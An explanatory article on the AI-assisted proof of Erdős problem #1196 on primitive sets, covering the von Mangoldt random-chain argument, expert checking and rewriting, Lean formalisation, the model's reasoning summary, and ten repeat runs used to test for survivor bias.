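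David Lubell published a very short proof in 1966, the year of the conjecture. It starts with all N objects and removes them one at a time, in random order, until none are left. This process passes through exactly one subset of each size, and all subsets of a given size are equally likely. For example, four objects have six pairs, so the process passes through any given pair with probability 1/6. It can never pass through two members of the family, because the one it reached first would contain the other. The probabilities of passing through each member therefore add up to at most 1.

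The same argument works for numbers if the objects are primes. Each subset of {2, 3, 5, 7} corresponds to the product of its members, which is a divisor of 210, and containment becomes divisibility. The six pairs become 6, 10, 14, 15, 21 and 35, a primitive set whose contributions total exactly 1. There are at most six subsets of any given size, so every divisor contributes at least 1/6, and no primitive set of divisors of 210 has more than six members.

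The process in this example is a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. From 30 it moves to 6, 10 or 15 with probability 1/3 each, no matter how it reached 30.

For #1196, the chain has to cover all whole numbers, including those with repeated prime factors, and its probabilities have to match 1/(n log n). Giving every prime factor an equal chance of being removed does not work. Tao remarked in the discussion thread on Bloom's site that a process of this kind "does not come close to preserving" 1/(n log n). The successful chain removes large primes more often than small ones.

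### The von Mangoldt process

The von Mangoldt function, written Λ(q), equals log p when q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For example, Λ(2), Λ(4) and Λ(8) are all log 2, or about 0.693, Λ(3) and Λ(9) are log 3, or about 1.099, and Λ(6) is 0. Number theorists often use the function to study primes because its values over all the divisors of n add up to log n.

For n = 12, the divisors 2 and 4 each contribute log 2 and the divisor 3 contributes log 3, which add up to log 12. In general, if the prime p appears exactly v times in the factorization of n, then p, p², ..., pᵛ each contribute log p, for a total of v log p. Adding these totals over all the primes in n gives log n.

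Since the values are never negative and add up to log n, dividing them by log n turns them into probabilities. The von Mangoldt process moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, and it stops at 1. From 12 it makes one of three moves:

| Divide by q | Move to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12 = 0.279 |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12 = 0.279 |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12 = 0.442 |

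It then repeats the procedure from the new number. From 6 it moves to 3 with probability 0.387 and to 2 with probability 0.613. From 4 it moves to 2 or directly to 1, with probability 1/2 each. Erdős's 1935 argument used only the path that always removes the largest prime factor. Starting from 12, that path is 12, 4, 2, 1, and it has probability 0.442 × 0.5 = 0.221.

The additional paths matter because they reach every divisor. The largest-prime path from 60 misses 6, but the von Mangoldt process reaches it with probability 0.19, through either 30 or 12. Whenever one number divides another, some path of the process contains both, so the argument can use the full condition that no member of a primitive set divides another.

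### The proof as a flow between numbers

Alexeev and colleagues give several versions of the proof. The version that needs the least probability treats the process as a flow, in which each number passes a certain quantity down to its divisors. Draw an arrow from nq to n for every n and every prime power q, and give it the weight

w(nq → n) = Λ(q) / (nq log²(nq)).

This is 1/(nq log(nq)), the term nq would add to an Erdős sum, multiplied by Λ(q)/log(nq), the probability that the process moves from nq to n. Each number's term is therefore split among its divisors in proportion to the probabilities of moving to them. For 12, the term is 1/(12 log 12) = 0.0335, of which 0.0094 goes to 6, the same amount to 3, and 0.0148 to 4.

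The total outflow at n is exact. It is the sum of Λ(q)/(n log² n) over the divisors q of n, and since the values of Λ add up to log n,

outflow at n = log n / (n log² n) = 1/(n log n).

The inflow at n comes from all the multiples nq:

inflow at n = (1/n) × the sum over all q of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)).

To estimate it, one needs another theorem of Mertens, which states that the sum of Λ(q)/q over all q up to t equals log t, apart from an error that stays bounded. Up to 10, for example, the sum is 1.695 and log 10 is 2.303. The gap of 0.608 is already close to its limiting value, γ ≈ 0.577. Since log t is also the integral of 1/u from 1 to t, Λ(q) behaves on average as if it were 1, and an integral can replace the sum:

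∫ from 1 to ∞ of dt / (t log²(nt)) = 1/log n.

The substitution u = log(nt) turns this into the integral of 1/u² from log n to infinity. The replacement costs little, because the factor 1/log²(nt) falls steadily from 1/log² n to zero as t grows. A bounded error in Mertens' theorem therefore changes the result by at most a constant times 1/log² n, and

inflow at n = 1/(n log n) + O(1/(n log² n)).

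Inflow and outflow therefore nearly balance at every large number. At one million the inflow is about 4 percent smaller than the outflow, and the relative gap shrinks like γ/log n.

Let A be a primitive set in which every member is at least x. It is enough to consider finite sets, because the sum over an infinite set is the limit of the sums over its finite parts, and the bound will not depend on how many members A has. Let Ω be the set of all numbers that are at least x and divide some member of A. For example, if A = {12, 20} and x = 5, then Ω = {5, 6, 10, 12, 20}.

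Add up the inflows of all the numbers in Ω, and separately add up their outflows. Every arrow between two numbers in Ω appears once in each total, so these arrows cancel in the difference. This leaves the flow that enters Ω from outside minus the flow that leaves Ω. At each n the inflow and outflow differ by at most a constant times 1/(n log² n), and the sum of 1/(n log² n) over all n from x upwards is about 1/log x. Therefore

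flow entering Ω = flow leaving Ω + O(1/log x).

Primitivity comes in at only one point, the estimate of the flow entering Ω. Let a be a member of A. Every arrow into a starts at some larger multiple aq. If aq were in Ω, it would divide some member b of A. Then a would divide b as well, and b would be larger than a, which is impossible in a primitive set. So every arrow into a starts outside Ω, and the entire inflow at a counts towards the flow entering Ω. Adding this up over all members of A gives

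flow entering Ω ≥ f(A) − O(1/log x).

In the small example, the arrows into 12 start at 24, 36, 48, 60 and so on, none of which is in Ω. If A also contained 60, it would no longer be primitive. The arrow from 60 to 12 would then lie inside Ω, and part of the inflow at 12 would not be counted.

The remaining step is to bound the flow leaving Ω. An arrow from a number in Ω ends at a divisor of that number. This divisor also divides a member of A, so it is outside Ω only if it is less than x. The flow leaving Ω is therefore at most the flow across x, which is the total weight of all arrows that start at x or above and end below x.

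Fix an endpoint n below x. The arrows that reach it from across x are those with q at least x/n, and Mertens' theorem allows the same replacement of a sum by an integral as before:

(1/n) × ∫ from x/n to ∞ of dt / (t log²(nt)) = 1/(n log x).

The value of the integral is 1/log x for every n, because nt starts at x whichever n one picks. Each n below x thus receives about 1/(n log x) from across x, with a relative error of order 1/log x. The sum of 1/n over all n below x is log x + O(1), so the logarithms cancel:

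flow across x = (log x + O(1)) × (1/log x + O(1/log² x)) = 1 + O(1/log x).

Putting the estimates together gives

f(A) ≤ flow leaving Ω + O(1/log x) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x),

which proves the conjecture.

Alexeev and colleagues remove the first of these two errors by proving that the inflow never exceeds the outflow at any n ≥ 2, so f(A) is at most the flow across x, with nothing added. The remaining excess over 1 comes mainly from the sum of 1/n. For x equal to one million, this sum is 14.393 and log x is 13.816, a ratio of 1.042. Nat Sothanaphan, who wrote the account of #728, used GPT to analyse a variant of the argument and obtained the bound 1 + γ/log x + O(1/log² x). At one million, γ/log x is 0.042, which matches the excess in that ratio.

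### The same argument with random chains

The flow can equivalently be described by random paths. Choose a large cutoff X, release mass at each number between x and X, and let it all move down by the von Mangoldt process. Alexeev and colleagues choose the starting amounts so that the total mass passing through each n in this range is exactly 1/(n log n). The amount released at n is therefore 1/(n log n) minus the mass arriving from above. This difference is never negative because the inflow never exceeds the outflow. Each path meets A at most once, so the mass passing through members of A, which is f(A), cannot exceed the mass released. All of the released mass eventually drops below x, so its total is at most the flow across x, which is 1 + O(1/log x). Dividing every amount by the total released gives probabilities, and the probabilities of hitting the members of A add up to at most 1, as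 in Lubell's proof.

There is also a version with a single starting point. It replaces 1/(n log n) with a slightly different weight,

ν(n) = ∫ from 1 to ∞ of log n / (ζ(s) nˢ) ds for n > 1, with ν(1) = 1,

where ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ... is the Riemann zeta function. With this weight, inflow and outflow balance exactly at every number. Tao conjectured in the discussion thread that such a weight existed, and George Lowther proved it. Barreto and the mathematician Will Sawin independently found the formula.

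The exact balance follows from a standard identity, according to which the sum of Λ(q)/qˢ over all q is −ζ′(s)/ζ(s). The inflow at n is the sum over q of ν(nq)Λ(q)/log(nq). The factor log(nq) in ν(nq) cancels the denominator, and the identity then turns the sum into the integral of −ζ′(s)/(ζ(s)² nˢ). Since −ζ′/ζ² is the derivative of 1/ζ, integration by parts gives ν(n) again. For large n, most of the integral comes from s near 1, where 1/ζ(s) is close to s − 1. This makes ν(n) close to 1/(n log n), or more precisely

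ν(n) = (1 − 2γ/log n + O(1/log² n)) / (n log n).

An exactly balanced weight ν lets the process run in reverse. The upward process starts at 1 and moves from n to nq with probability ν(nq)Λ(q)/(ν(n) log(nq)). These probabilities sum to 1 because ν is balanced. The process produces an infinite divisibility chain that passes through each n with probability exactly ν(n). A divisibility chain can meet a primitive set at most once, so the sum of ν(a) over any primitive set is at most 1, with no error term and no condition on the size of its members. Converting ν(a) back to 1/(a log a) reintroduces the error term and gives f(A) ≤ 1 + 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x). The leading term of the excess over 1, 2γ/log x, is twice that in Sothanaphan's bound.

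### Why this weighting works

If the conjecture was true, a general duality theorem guaranteed that random chains suitable for proving it existed. Suppose that each number has a weight and that the total weight of every primitive set is at most M. Then there is a random collection of divisibility chains, with total mass at most M, in which the chains through each number have mass at least equal to that number's weight. In his blog post on the paper, Tao derives this from a theorem of Richard Stanley and linear programming duality. The theorem does not construct the chains, and it gives no reason to expect a Markov chain with a simple formula.

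For a Markov chain to work directly, the inflow at n should not exceed 1/(n log n) when every number m sends out 1/(m log m). Natural alternatives to the von Mangoldt process fail this test. The table compares them to leading order at two extremes, large primes and large powers of 2.

| Rule for dividing n | Moves from 12 | Inflow ÷ outflow at a large prime | Inflow ÷ outflow at a large power of 2 |
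|---|---|---|---|
| By its largest prime factor | to 4 | 0.69 | grows without limit |
| By a single prime p, with probability v log p / log n, where p occurs v times in n | to 6 (0.558) or 4 (0.442) | 1 | 1.5 |
| By a prime power q, with probability Λ(q)/log n | to 6 (0.279), 3 (0.279) or 4 (0.442) | 1 | 1 |

Under the largest-prime rule, arrows reach n only from np, where p is a prime at least as large as P(n), the largest prime factor of n. Summed over these primes, the inflow to n is about log(1 + log n / log P(n)) times the outflow. The inflow is therefore far larger than the outflow when n has only small prime factors. For example, the factor is log 11, or 2.4, if P(n) is about the tenth root of n, but log 2, or 0.69, if n is prime.

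The weight that balances this process is close to 1/(n log P(n)), and the factor of e^γ in the older argument comes from replacing that weight with 1/(n log n). Alexeev and colleagues show that the 1935 argument is itself a random-chain argument. When the largest-prime process runs upwards from 1, the probability that it passes through n equals the density of n's family of multiples.

Removing single primes at random comes much closer. It also cannot skip the numbers with exactly k prime factors, whereas the von Mangoldt process can jump over a primitive set because it sometimes divides by 4 or 9 in one step. Starting from 12, for example, the von Mangoldt process moves straight to 3 with probability 0.279, missing both 4 and 6.

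Barreto found an explicit balanced weight for the single-prime process, and its total over the numbers with exactly k prime factors is 1 for every k ≥ 1. For large n, however, this weight is close to 1/(n log n) divided by v! for each prime that occurs v times in n. If 2 occurs six times, for example, the divisor includes 6! = 720. A bound on the sum of these weights constrains a primitive set of multiples of 64 only weakly, so it does not prove the conjecture.

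Another participant in the thread on Bloom's site pointed out that the factorials come from how Barreto obtained his formula. The process has many balanced weights, and one of them is probably close to 1/(n log n), though it may have no neat formula. Tao agreed, because large numbers typically have few repeated prime factors, so the two processes behave almost identically. The single-prime process might therefore also lead to a proof, though the proof would be harder.

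The von Mangoldt process avoids the difficulty by treating repeated primes differently. The arrows from 24 to 12 and from 30 to 15 both divide by 2. Under the single-prime rule, the chance of dividing by 2 is proportional to 3 log 2 for 24, which contains three 2s, and to log 2 for 30. The inflow at a number under that rule therefore depends on how often each prime already occurs in it. In the von Mangoldt process, the chance is proportional to log 2 for both 24 and 30, and the other 2s in 24 count towards separate moves that divide by 4 and by 8.

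As a result, the formula for the inflow at n depends on n only through its size. If the weights of the multiples nq depend only on their size, the weight arriving at n depends only on the size of n, and a smooth weight such as 1/(n log n) can reproduce itself. The factorisation of n makes no difference, and the participant who had commented on Barreto's weight said this is why the approach works so well.

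There is also little freedom in the choice of Λ. Suppose that a process divides n by q with probability w(q)/C(n), where w depends only on q and C(n) is the sum of w over the divisors of n. Setting C(n) = log n makes the inflow easy to calculate, and it forces w to be the von Mangoldt function Λ, because the sums over divisors determine w. Someone in the thread tried to reconstruct the proof with GPT-5.4 Thinking, a related model, and reported that it strongly favoured C(n) = log n for this reason. GPT-5.4 Pro could plausibly have reached the idea this way, but the reconstruction is not evidence that it did.

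The process is simple, but its jumps make the bound looser than it could be, because mass is lost when it jumps over sets such as the numbers with exactly k prime factors. Alexeev and colleagues expect that the error of order 1/log x can be improved, perhaps by a great deal, and suggest that another chain may be better for this.

### The model's proof and the later rewording

This account of the proof follows the wording of the later paper, but the model made the essential choice, which was to use the von Mangoldt process. Tao called that process "a prominent feature of the original run" in the thread. He described the final proof as essentially an LYM-type argument, in which a random chain with the right hitting probabilities controls a primitive set.

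But GPT-5.4 Pro's proof did not present the idea in the form above. Tao's blog post credits the AI-assisted proofs with the switch to the von Mangoldt chain, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". He complained in the thread that the proof covered routine steps at length and did not emphasize its most original ones. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant.

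Press accounts differ on how much probability the model used. The Decoder reports that Barreto credited the model with a Markov chain technique that mathematicians had overlooked. According to Nature, GPT solved the problem in its original language, and Tao said that the solution established a link to probability only implicitly. The two descriptions can be reconciled because the same weights Λ(q)/log n can serve as coefficients in an inequality or as the probabilities of a random step, with no change to the calculation.

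The general theory came afterwards. It includes the exactly balanced weight ν, which people worked out in the thread, and the reading of the 1935 argument as a chain that always removes the largest prime. Alexeev and colleagues also built a framework of upward and downward chains that applies to other problems. They state that the human authors produced and reviewed the final proofs, using the AI-generated ones as starting points where appropriate. GPT also contributed to the later material. For example, the general inequality behind the statement that f(A) is at most the flow across x grew out of a comment that GPT suggested while they were preparing the paper.

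## Checking and rewriting the model's proof

Price had the model's proof in a form he could share by the early evening of 13 April. A reader in a second Hacker News thread linked to the paper on Overleaf, a website for writing LaTeX documents. Overleaf's project identifiers begin with a timestamp, as ChatGPT's links appear to. The Overleaf timestamp is 5:44 p.m. British time, four minutes after the one in the chat link. Price would hardly have needed a LaTeX project four minutes into an 80-minute run, so the chat link's timestamp probably marks the end of the conversation. That would put the prompt at about 3:50 p.m. or earlier.

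### Barreto's reading

Price sent the result to Barreto, then a second-year undergraduate. Scientific American reports that Barreto realised it was special and notified experts, who quickly took an interest. Price also posted the solution on Bloom's site. It was public by the next day, 14 April, at the latest, judging by a post on X that was apparently from Price's account. The same Hacker News reader linked to that post alongside the paper, and its ID number encodes a posting time of 2:53 p.m.

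An undergraduate with Barreto's interests could follow most of the formulas, since a first course on analytic number theory usually covers the identity for the von Mangoldt function and Mertens' theorems. Such a reader can notice a missing case, a conclusion weaker than the one announced, or a circular argument. He can also see that a proof opens differently from the earlier papers. He would find it harder to be sure that every error term is as small as the text claims, or that nobody has published the argument before, as Barreto had learned from #333.

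So his reading could not show that the proof was correct, but it gave specialists a reason to spend time on it. They need one because AI systems now produce far more purported proofs than anyone can check. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that a model's output can look convincing and that "it takes a lot of time to figure out if there is a mistake".

### What the specialists could test

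The specialists did much of their reading in public, in the discussion thread for #1196. Lichtman was an obvious person to judge the proof. In remarks quoted on Hacker News, he wrote that he had been thinking about the problem for seven years, had often discussed it with Maynard, and had consulted Pomerance and several other experts.

The error terms are the riskiest part of a proof like this. If the gaps between inflow and outflow were of order 1/(n log n) instead of 1/(n log² n), their sum would be infinite and the argument would fail. A reader therefore has to check that Mertens' theorem gives the second power of the logarithm, with the same constant for every n.

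The estimate also needs adjusting when n is just below x. The flow from across x into n uses the prime powers q that are at least x/n. For x = 1,000 and n = 900, x/n is about 1.11, but the smallest prime power is 2, so the estimate cannot start at x/n. Alexeev and colleagues start the sum at 2 or x/n, whichever is larger. For n = 900, the first arrow then comes from 1,800, well beyond x, and the flow into 900 is below the bound.

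A specialist can also check whether an argument would prove something false. Lichtman's L-primitive sets, which satisfy only the weaker condition implicit in Erdős's 1935 proof, are a good test because some of them have sums close to 1.781 however large their smallest element is. The new argument would have to be wrong if it worked for those sets too, but it does not work for them. For the L-primitive set {6, 60}, for example, the arrows into 6 from 12 and 30 start inside Ω because both numbers divide 60, so the proof cannot count their share of the inflow.

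Another question was whether the proof was already in the literature. One commenter on Hacker News asked how anyone knew that the model was not "regurgitating a solution that came before it". A general search can miss a forgotten paper, as has happened on Bloom's site. But Lichtman had written much of the recent literature on primitive sets and had asked other experts about this conjecture. It is unlikely that they all missed a published proof. Alexeev and colleagues conclude that the method "seems to have been overlooked" since 1935, though they note that its ingredients were familiar in neighbouring subjects.

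### A badly written proof of a short argument

Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor", and heise online reports that the proof was by no means ready for publication. But he also placed it among the most elegant proofs in mathematics, and in the remarks quoted on Hacker News he said it "becomes strikingly compact post-hoc".

"Quite poor" is a judgement of the text, in which routine estimates obscured the one unusual choice, the weights Λ(q)/log n. A reader who doesn't know that this choice matters has to check every line with equal care. Once someone has pointed it out, a number theorist could calculate most of the other steps unaided.

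Scientific American reported a little over a week after the posting that Lichtman and Tao had already shortened the proof to bring out the key insight. The main proof in Alexeev and colleagues' paper takes little more than a page, given the preliminary estimates for sums of Λ. A participant in the thread on Bloom's site fitted the version with flows into a single comment.

The word "post-hoc" matters in Lichtman's description. He added that the construction is "quite special among many similar variations", so the proof may have been hard to find even though its final version is short.

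The idea that made a short proof possible came from the model, but the people who rewrote the proof contributed some of its elegance and most of the exposition that readers now find clear. Tao wrote that the AI-generated paper had "inadvertently highlighted" a connection between the prime factors of numbers and Markov processes, which mathematicians then made explicit.

Rewriting can introduce mistakes. Tao's blog post of 4 May, on the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, reverses the inequality in the definition of a "sub-invariant" weight. The post says the inflow at each number must be at least the outflow, but it should be at most the outflow, as in the paper. A mathematician who knows what the definition is for will easily correct it. In the forum thread, someone asked ChatGPT to draw a poster explaining the result, and another participant, with help from GPT-5.5 Thinking, listed several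 errors in it, including a wrong step in the downward chain. None of these errors affects the theorem.

### The Lean proof

The computer proof checker Lean addresses what Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". No mathematician can personally check every result that new work relies on, so in practice they trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. Price's proof had neither advantage, but a Lean check does not depend on the author's reputation or a reader's attention.

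To use Lean, someone writes the theorem as a precise formal statement, then a proof in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small core program, the kernel, checks the steps, applying the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote them. An author who leaves a gap must mark it with a placeholder, and a single command lists any placeholder or extra assumption on which the final theorem depends.

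The Lean proof of #1196 came from Gauss, a system built by Math, Inc., a Californian start-up with which Lichtman is involved. The company calls Gauss an "autoformalization agent", an AI system that turns ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. According to Math, Inc., Gauss had earlier written most of a Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. That proof has about 25,000 lines and about 1,100 theorems and definitions. People supplied some of its structure and reviewed the key lemmas.

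For #1196, Castelvecchi reports that Barreto used the company's software and that the formalisation was automatic. He calls this a rare case, since much of current mathematics is still hard to express in Lean. It probably helped that Lean's main library already contains the von Mangoldt function and the identity for its sum over divisors, that the proof needs only an elementary version of Mertens' theorem, and that the rest is mostly sums and inequalities.

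Math, Inc. published the result as *Primitive Sets Above x in Lean*. Alexeev and colleagues cite a fixed snapshot of the files and their Lean version (4.30.0-rc1), so anyone can download the same files and rerun the check. Lichtman's connection with the company therefore has little bearing on whether the theorem is true.

They say Gauss formalised "a version of our proof" of the theorem on primitive sets beyond x. The Lean check therefore confirms the theorem and one complete argument for it, but not every sentence that GPT-5.4 Pro wrote on 13 April. Readers have to rely on the specialists who read the model's own text to know how good it was.

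### Comparing the formal statement with the question

Lean also does not check whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. Erdős posed another problem, #124, in more than one form, and a proof of one form need not settle the others. In comments preserved in a chat archive of the Lean community (2025), Bloom confirmed that a Lean proof of #124 was correct for a problem Erdős had asked "in at least one source".

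The question in #1196 is less ambiguous, but its formal version still needs careful reading. Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures written in Lean includes a translation of the question in Bloom's entry. The translated question is whether there is a function o, shrinking to zero, such that for every x > 0 and every primitive set A of numbers that are at least x, the sum is less than 1 + o(x).

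The order of these phrases is essential. The function o comes first, so the same function has to work for every set. If each set could have its own function, the statement would be almost trivial. Any one set has a smallest member, so one could choose a function that is large up to that point and zero beyond it, and the inequality would hold.

Anyone checking the formal statement also needs to know two of Lean's conventions. Lean's library gives the value 0 to any infinite sum that does not converge, so an upper bound of about 1 would count as true even for a sum that is actually infinite. This causes no trouble here, because Erdős proved in 1935 that the sums over primitive sets converge. Lean also treats division by zero as giving 0, so for the set {1}, which the formal statement allows, the term 1/(a log a) is 0. This is harmless in #1196 too, but in another problem either convention could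 make a hard question trivial.

DeepMind's file and Math, Inc.'s proof are separate, so a reader has to make the same comparison with the statement that Math, Inc. proved. This is still far less work than checking the proof by hand, because the reader only has to check the statement and its definitions, which take up a few lines, and the kernel checks the rest.

### How long it took

When The Decoder first reported the solution, formal verification was still under way. By the end of April, heise online reported that Bloom's site listed the problem as solved and that the Lean check had succeeded. The check was therefore complete at most a little over two weeks after Price's prompt. The site's label became "proved (Lean)", which means that the problem was solved in the affirmative and the proof verified in Lean. The entry, last edited on 12 May, credits the solution to GPT-5.4 Pro, "prompted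 by Price".

Mathematicians accepted the result without waiting for a journal to publish it. Alexeev and colleagues released their paper as a work in progress at the start of May because of the public interest. They planned to explore more applications and formalise more of its theorems before submitting it. By then the conjecture had several proofs, so it no longer depended on a single argument.

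In his blog post, Tao divides work on a mathematical problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. He uses "digesting" to mean turning the proof into a coherent account that connects it with earlier work and suggests where to go next. He writes that AI tools made the first two steps "extremely rapid" for #1196, while the third remained slower and required expert attention. Neither he nor Lichtman says how many hours experts spent. Three weeks passed between the prompt and the eight-author paper, but its authors also proved five other main theorems in that time, so checking and rewriting the proof of #1196 took only part of it.

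## The model's reasoning record and ten repeat runs

Readers could check and rewrite the proof without knowing how GPT-5.4 Pro had found it. Their main evidence of how the model found it was the reasoning summary in Price's shared chat. ChatGPT shows a summary instead of the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI keeps private. One participant in the discussion thread on Bloom's site said OpenAI does this because it fears that competitors would train their own models on the full reasoning.

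### What the reasoning summary contains

Tao read the summary after someone posted the link. He found that the model took up a random-chain argument like Lubell's early on, which is also the basis of the final proof. About halfway through, the model seemed to abandon it for quite different approaches, and at one point it looked for counterexamples before returning to random chains.

The weights in this last stage puzzled Tao. They were closer to the Mertens weight than to ν, the exactly balanced weight for the von Mangoldt process. The Mertens weight balances the largest-prime process and leads only to the old bound of 1.781. The summary never mentions the von Mangoldt function, and it doesn't show how the model got from the right kind of argument with apparently unsuitable weights to a finished proof with suitable ones.

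The summary condenses 80 minutes of reasoning and may have left out the passage where the model found the function, so this gap does not mean that the model found it late or by accident. Another participant discussed the omission with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which described the summary as having "dropped the rabbit", comparing the missing step to the rabbit in a magician's trick.

Tao called the record "quite a chaotic internal thought process" with many dead ends, but added that a mathematician's first attempts at a problem are probably just as chaotic. A reader in pr337h4m's Hacker News discussion liked its remarks of "Interesting!" and compared it to a researcher's notepad. The record omits the line where Λ first appears, which a notepad would probably include.

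### Asking the model to explain its choice

On 17 April, a computer scientist in the thread who said they were not a mathematician continued the shared chat and asked the model to trace the origins of its proof. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote the questions, which went deeper into the reasoning after each answer. Tao found the log "somewhat helpful, but still inconclusive" on the most important steps.

Tao wrote that he would most like to find where in the reasoning the idea of the von Mangoldt process first came up, and why the model did not later drop it as it had dropped so many others. To solve a problem, a solver has to have a good idea and also recognise it among many bad ones. Tao saw little of this filtering in the summary, yet the model had picked out the workable idea and carried out the remaining technical steps. He tentatively theorised that such models have become good at explaining arguments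 that people have already made, but are still weak at developing a strategy or constructing a new line of argument.

The computer scientist then used GPT-5.4 Thinking to question the model again, with Tao's comment as a guide. This did not reveal when the idea arose. According to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model kept the idea because "its defects were more repairable" than those of its rivals. Each doubt about the von Mangoldt approach had led to a small check that succeeded, for example that a chain can meet a primitive set only once, or that the total starting mass stays under control. A rival approach based on smallest prime factors had kept showing the same defect after several repairs.

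This account is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how the model reasoned. The successful checks are all steps in the finished proof, so someone who had read only the proof could have written much the same list. The model was also asked why it kept ideas, and a model will normally answer such a question with a reason, whether or not that reason played any part at the time. The full reasoning is unpublished, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the explanation against it.

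It is also unclear whether the model still had access to its earlier hidden reasoning when it answered. According to a GPT-5.4 Thinking response to another participant, which cited OpenAI's own research, follow-up questions can reveal unstated reasoning, especially if the model has this access. Nobody in the thread established that a continued copy of a shared chat provides it. Without it, the model could only interpret the visible text, as Tao had done.

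OpenAI can avoid that difficulty because it holds the full records. When it released ten AI-generated proofs in August 2026, it included a document in which a model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from the unpublished reasoning, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Willison called this a decent level of transparency, but he also wanted to see the prompts and noted that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had tried without success. Outsiders still cannot check the reconstruction against the reasoning.

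### The worry about unreported failures

Tao's simpler explanation for the lack of a visible strategy was that the model may not have had one. People were running thousands of instances of these models on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a thousand attempts will produce about ten solutions, and each may look inspired to someone who never sees the 990 failures. heise online quoted Tao as calling this problem "survivor bias".

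He proposed running more instances of the models on #1196 with internet access off, to see how often they succeeded and whether their reasoning looked different. He asked anyone who did this to announce the experiment in advance and commit to reporting the results, whatever they were.

Arb Research, a research consultancy, then shared ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro with him. Another participant obtained the running times and the lengths of the answers from Gavin Leech of Arb:

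| Run | Time | Length of answer in bytes | Claimed a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 min 11 s | 6,826 | No |
| 2 | 58 min 55 s | 5,477 | Yes |
| 3 | 57 min 4 s | 4,318 | Yes |
| 4 | 52 min 10 s | 4,502 | Yes |
| 5 | 53 min 23 s | 4,060 | Yes |
| 6 | 47 min 23 s | 4,920 | Yes |
| 7 | 67 min 27 s | 4,933 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 min 11 s | 8,780 | No |
| 9 | 37 min 36 s | 5,919 | Yes |
| 10 | 62 min 37 s | 5,279 | Yes |

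Eight of the ten answers claimed a proof, and the other two only rated the conjecture as plausible. Run 8 stopped after two minutes. Leech did not know why, but thought it might have malfunctioned. The eight successful runs took 55 minutes on average, and none of the ten lasted as long as Price's 80 minutes. The two answers without a proof were the longest.

Arb did not announce these runs in the thread beforehand, so they did not fully meet Tao's conditions. But it reported the failed runs as well as the successful ones. Unless Arb made other runs that it did not share, the ten are a fair sample of what the model did with its prompt.

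### The von Mangoldt process in disguise

Almost all of the runs used random chains, and the name "Lubell method" appears in many of them. Several produced a proof that the sum of ν(a) over any primitive set is at most 1, a sharper inequality than the one in Price's chat. But Tao noticed that none of the runs highlighted the von Mangoldt process. The proofs differ less from run to run than they first appear to.

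Tao noticed a construction with random clocks in runs 4 and 7 and developed it in the thread into what Alexeev and colleagues call the zeta process. They describe this process as implicit in several of Arb's proofs.

For each prime p, the clocks are an endless list of independent random numbers, each of which is at least s with probability 1/pˢ, for every s > 0. For a fixed s above 1, the exponent of p is how many numbers in its list come before the first one below s. Multiplying the resulting prime powers gives a random whole number Z(s), which equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s)nˢ). For instance, Z(s) equals 1 with probability 0.61 at s = 2 and 0.09 at s = 1.1.

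If s decreases while the clocks stay fixed, each count stays the same or grows, so the earlier value of Z(s) divides the later one. As s falls towards 1, Z(s) moves up through an infinite divisibility chain, staying at each number until it jumps to a multiple of it.

Running the process the other way shows how it relates to Price's proof. Suppose that Z(s) is 12 and s rises. The factorization 2 × 2 × 3 depends on two clocks for the prime 2 and one for the prime 3. During a tiny increase ds, each clock for 2 drops out with probability log 2 × ds, and the clock for 3 drops out with probability log 3 × ds. If the second clock for 2 drops out before the others, one factor of 2 disappears and 12 becomes 6. If the first clock for 2 does, both factors of 2 disappear and 12 becomes 3. If the clock for 3 does, 12 becomes 4.

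The three outcomes have probabilities 0.279, 0.279 and 0.442, the same as in the von Mangoldt process. The clocks only add random waiting times between its steps. Tao also calculated that the probability that the chain ever visits n is exactly ν(n). One can therefore obtain ν in a proof without mentioning the von Mangoldt function.

Several of Arb's runs used a variant in which each prime's exponent increases by one at random times. Unlike the von Mangoldt process, this chain does not jump over numbers, but its probabilities are messier because they depend more on how each number factorizes.

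### How much the ten runs establish

Tao counted eight claimed successes "from a quick reading", and nobody in the thread reports checking all eight proofs line by line or in Lean. The main reason to trust them is that several reached the same exact inequality that people in the thread had derived another way. Tao also showed in detail that the clock construction leads to a valid proof, but this does not verify every line the model wrote in runs 4 and 7.

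The model could in principle have copied Price's proof, which was already online. Arb had only asked it not to search the internet, rather than turning access off as Tao had suggested. But if the model had found the proof or the thread, it would have seen the von Mangoldt process there, often by name, and it is unlikely that every run would then have left it out.

Ten runs are also a small sample. If all eight proofs are correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate (Wilson's method) is 49 to 94 percent. Excluding run 8 as a malfunction gives eight successes in nine runs and an interval of 57 to 98 percent. If a careful reading found fatal errors in three of the eight proofs, the interval would be 24 to 76 percent.

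Even so, the ten runs make it very unlikely that the first proof was a lucky run on a problem the model rarely solves. If the model had only a 20 percent chance on each run, it would produce eight or more proofs in ten runs about once in 13,000 times. Tao's worry still applies to the choice of problem, because people ran the model repeatedly on #1196 only after it had succeeded there. A high success rate on this problem does not imply a high rate on the hundreds of others that people had tried.

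GPT-5.4 was much less consistent on other hard problems. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes ten additional runs of the standard model, at a high reasoning setting, on the hardest tier of the group's mathematics benchmark. The model solved 38 percent of the problems at least once across the ten runs. It solved one problem, which no model had solved before, in only one run. Someone who saw only that run would overestimate the model, as Tao had feared. Epoch AI also tested GPT-5.4 Pro, the version Price used, on a set of open research problems, and it solved none.

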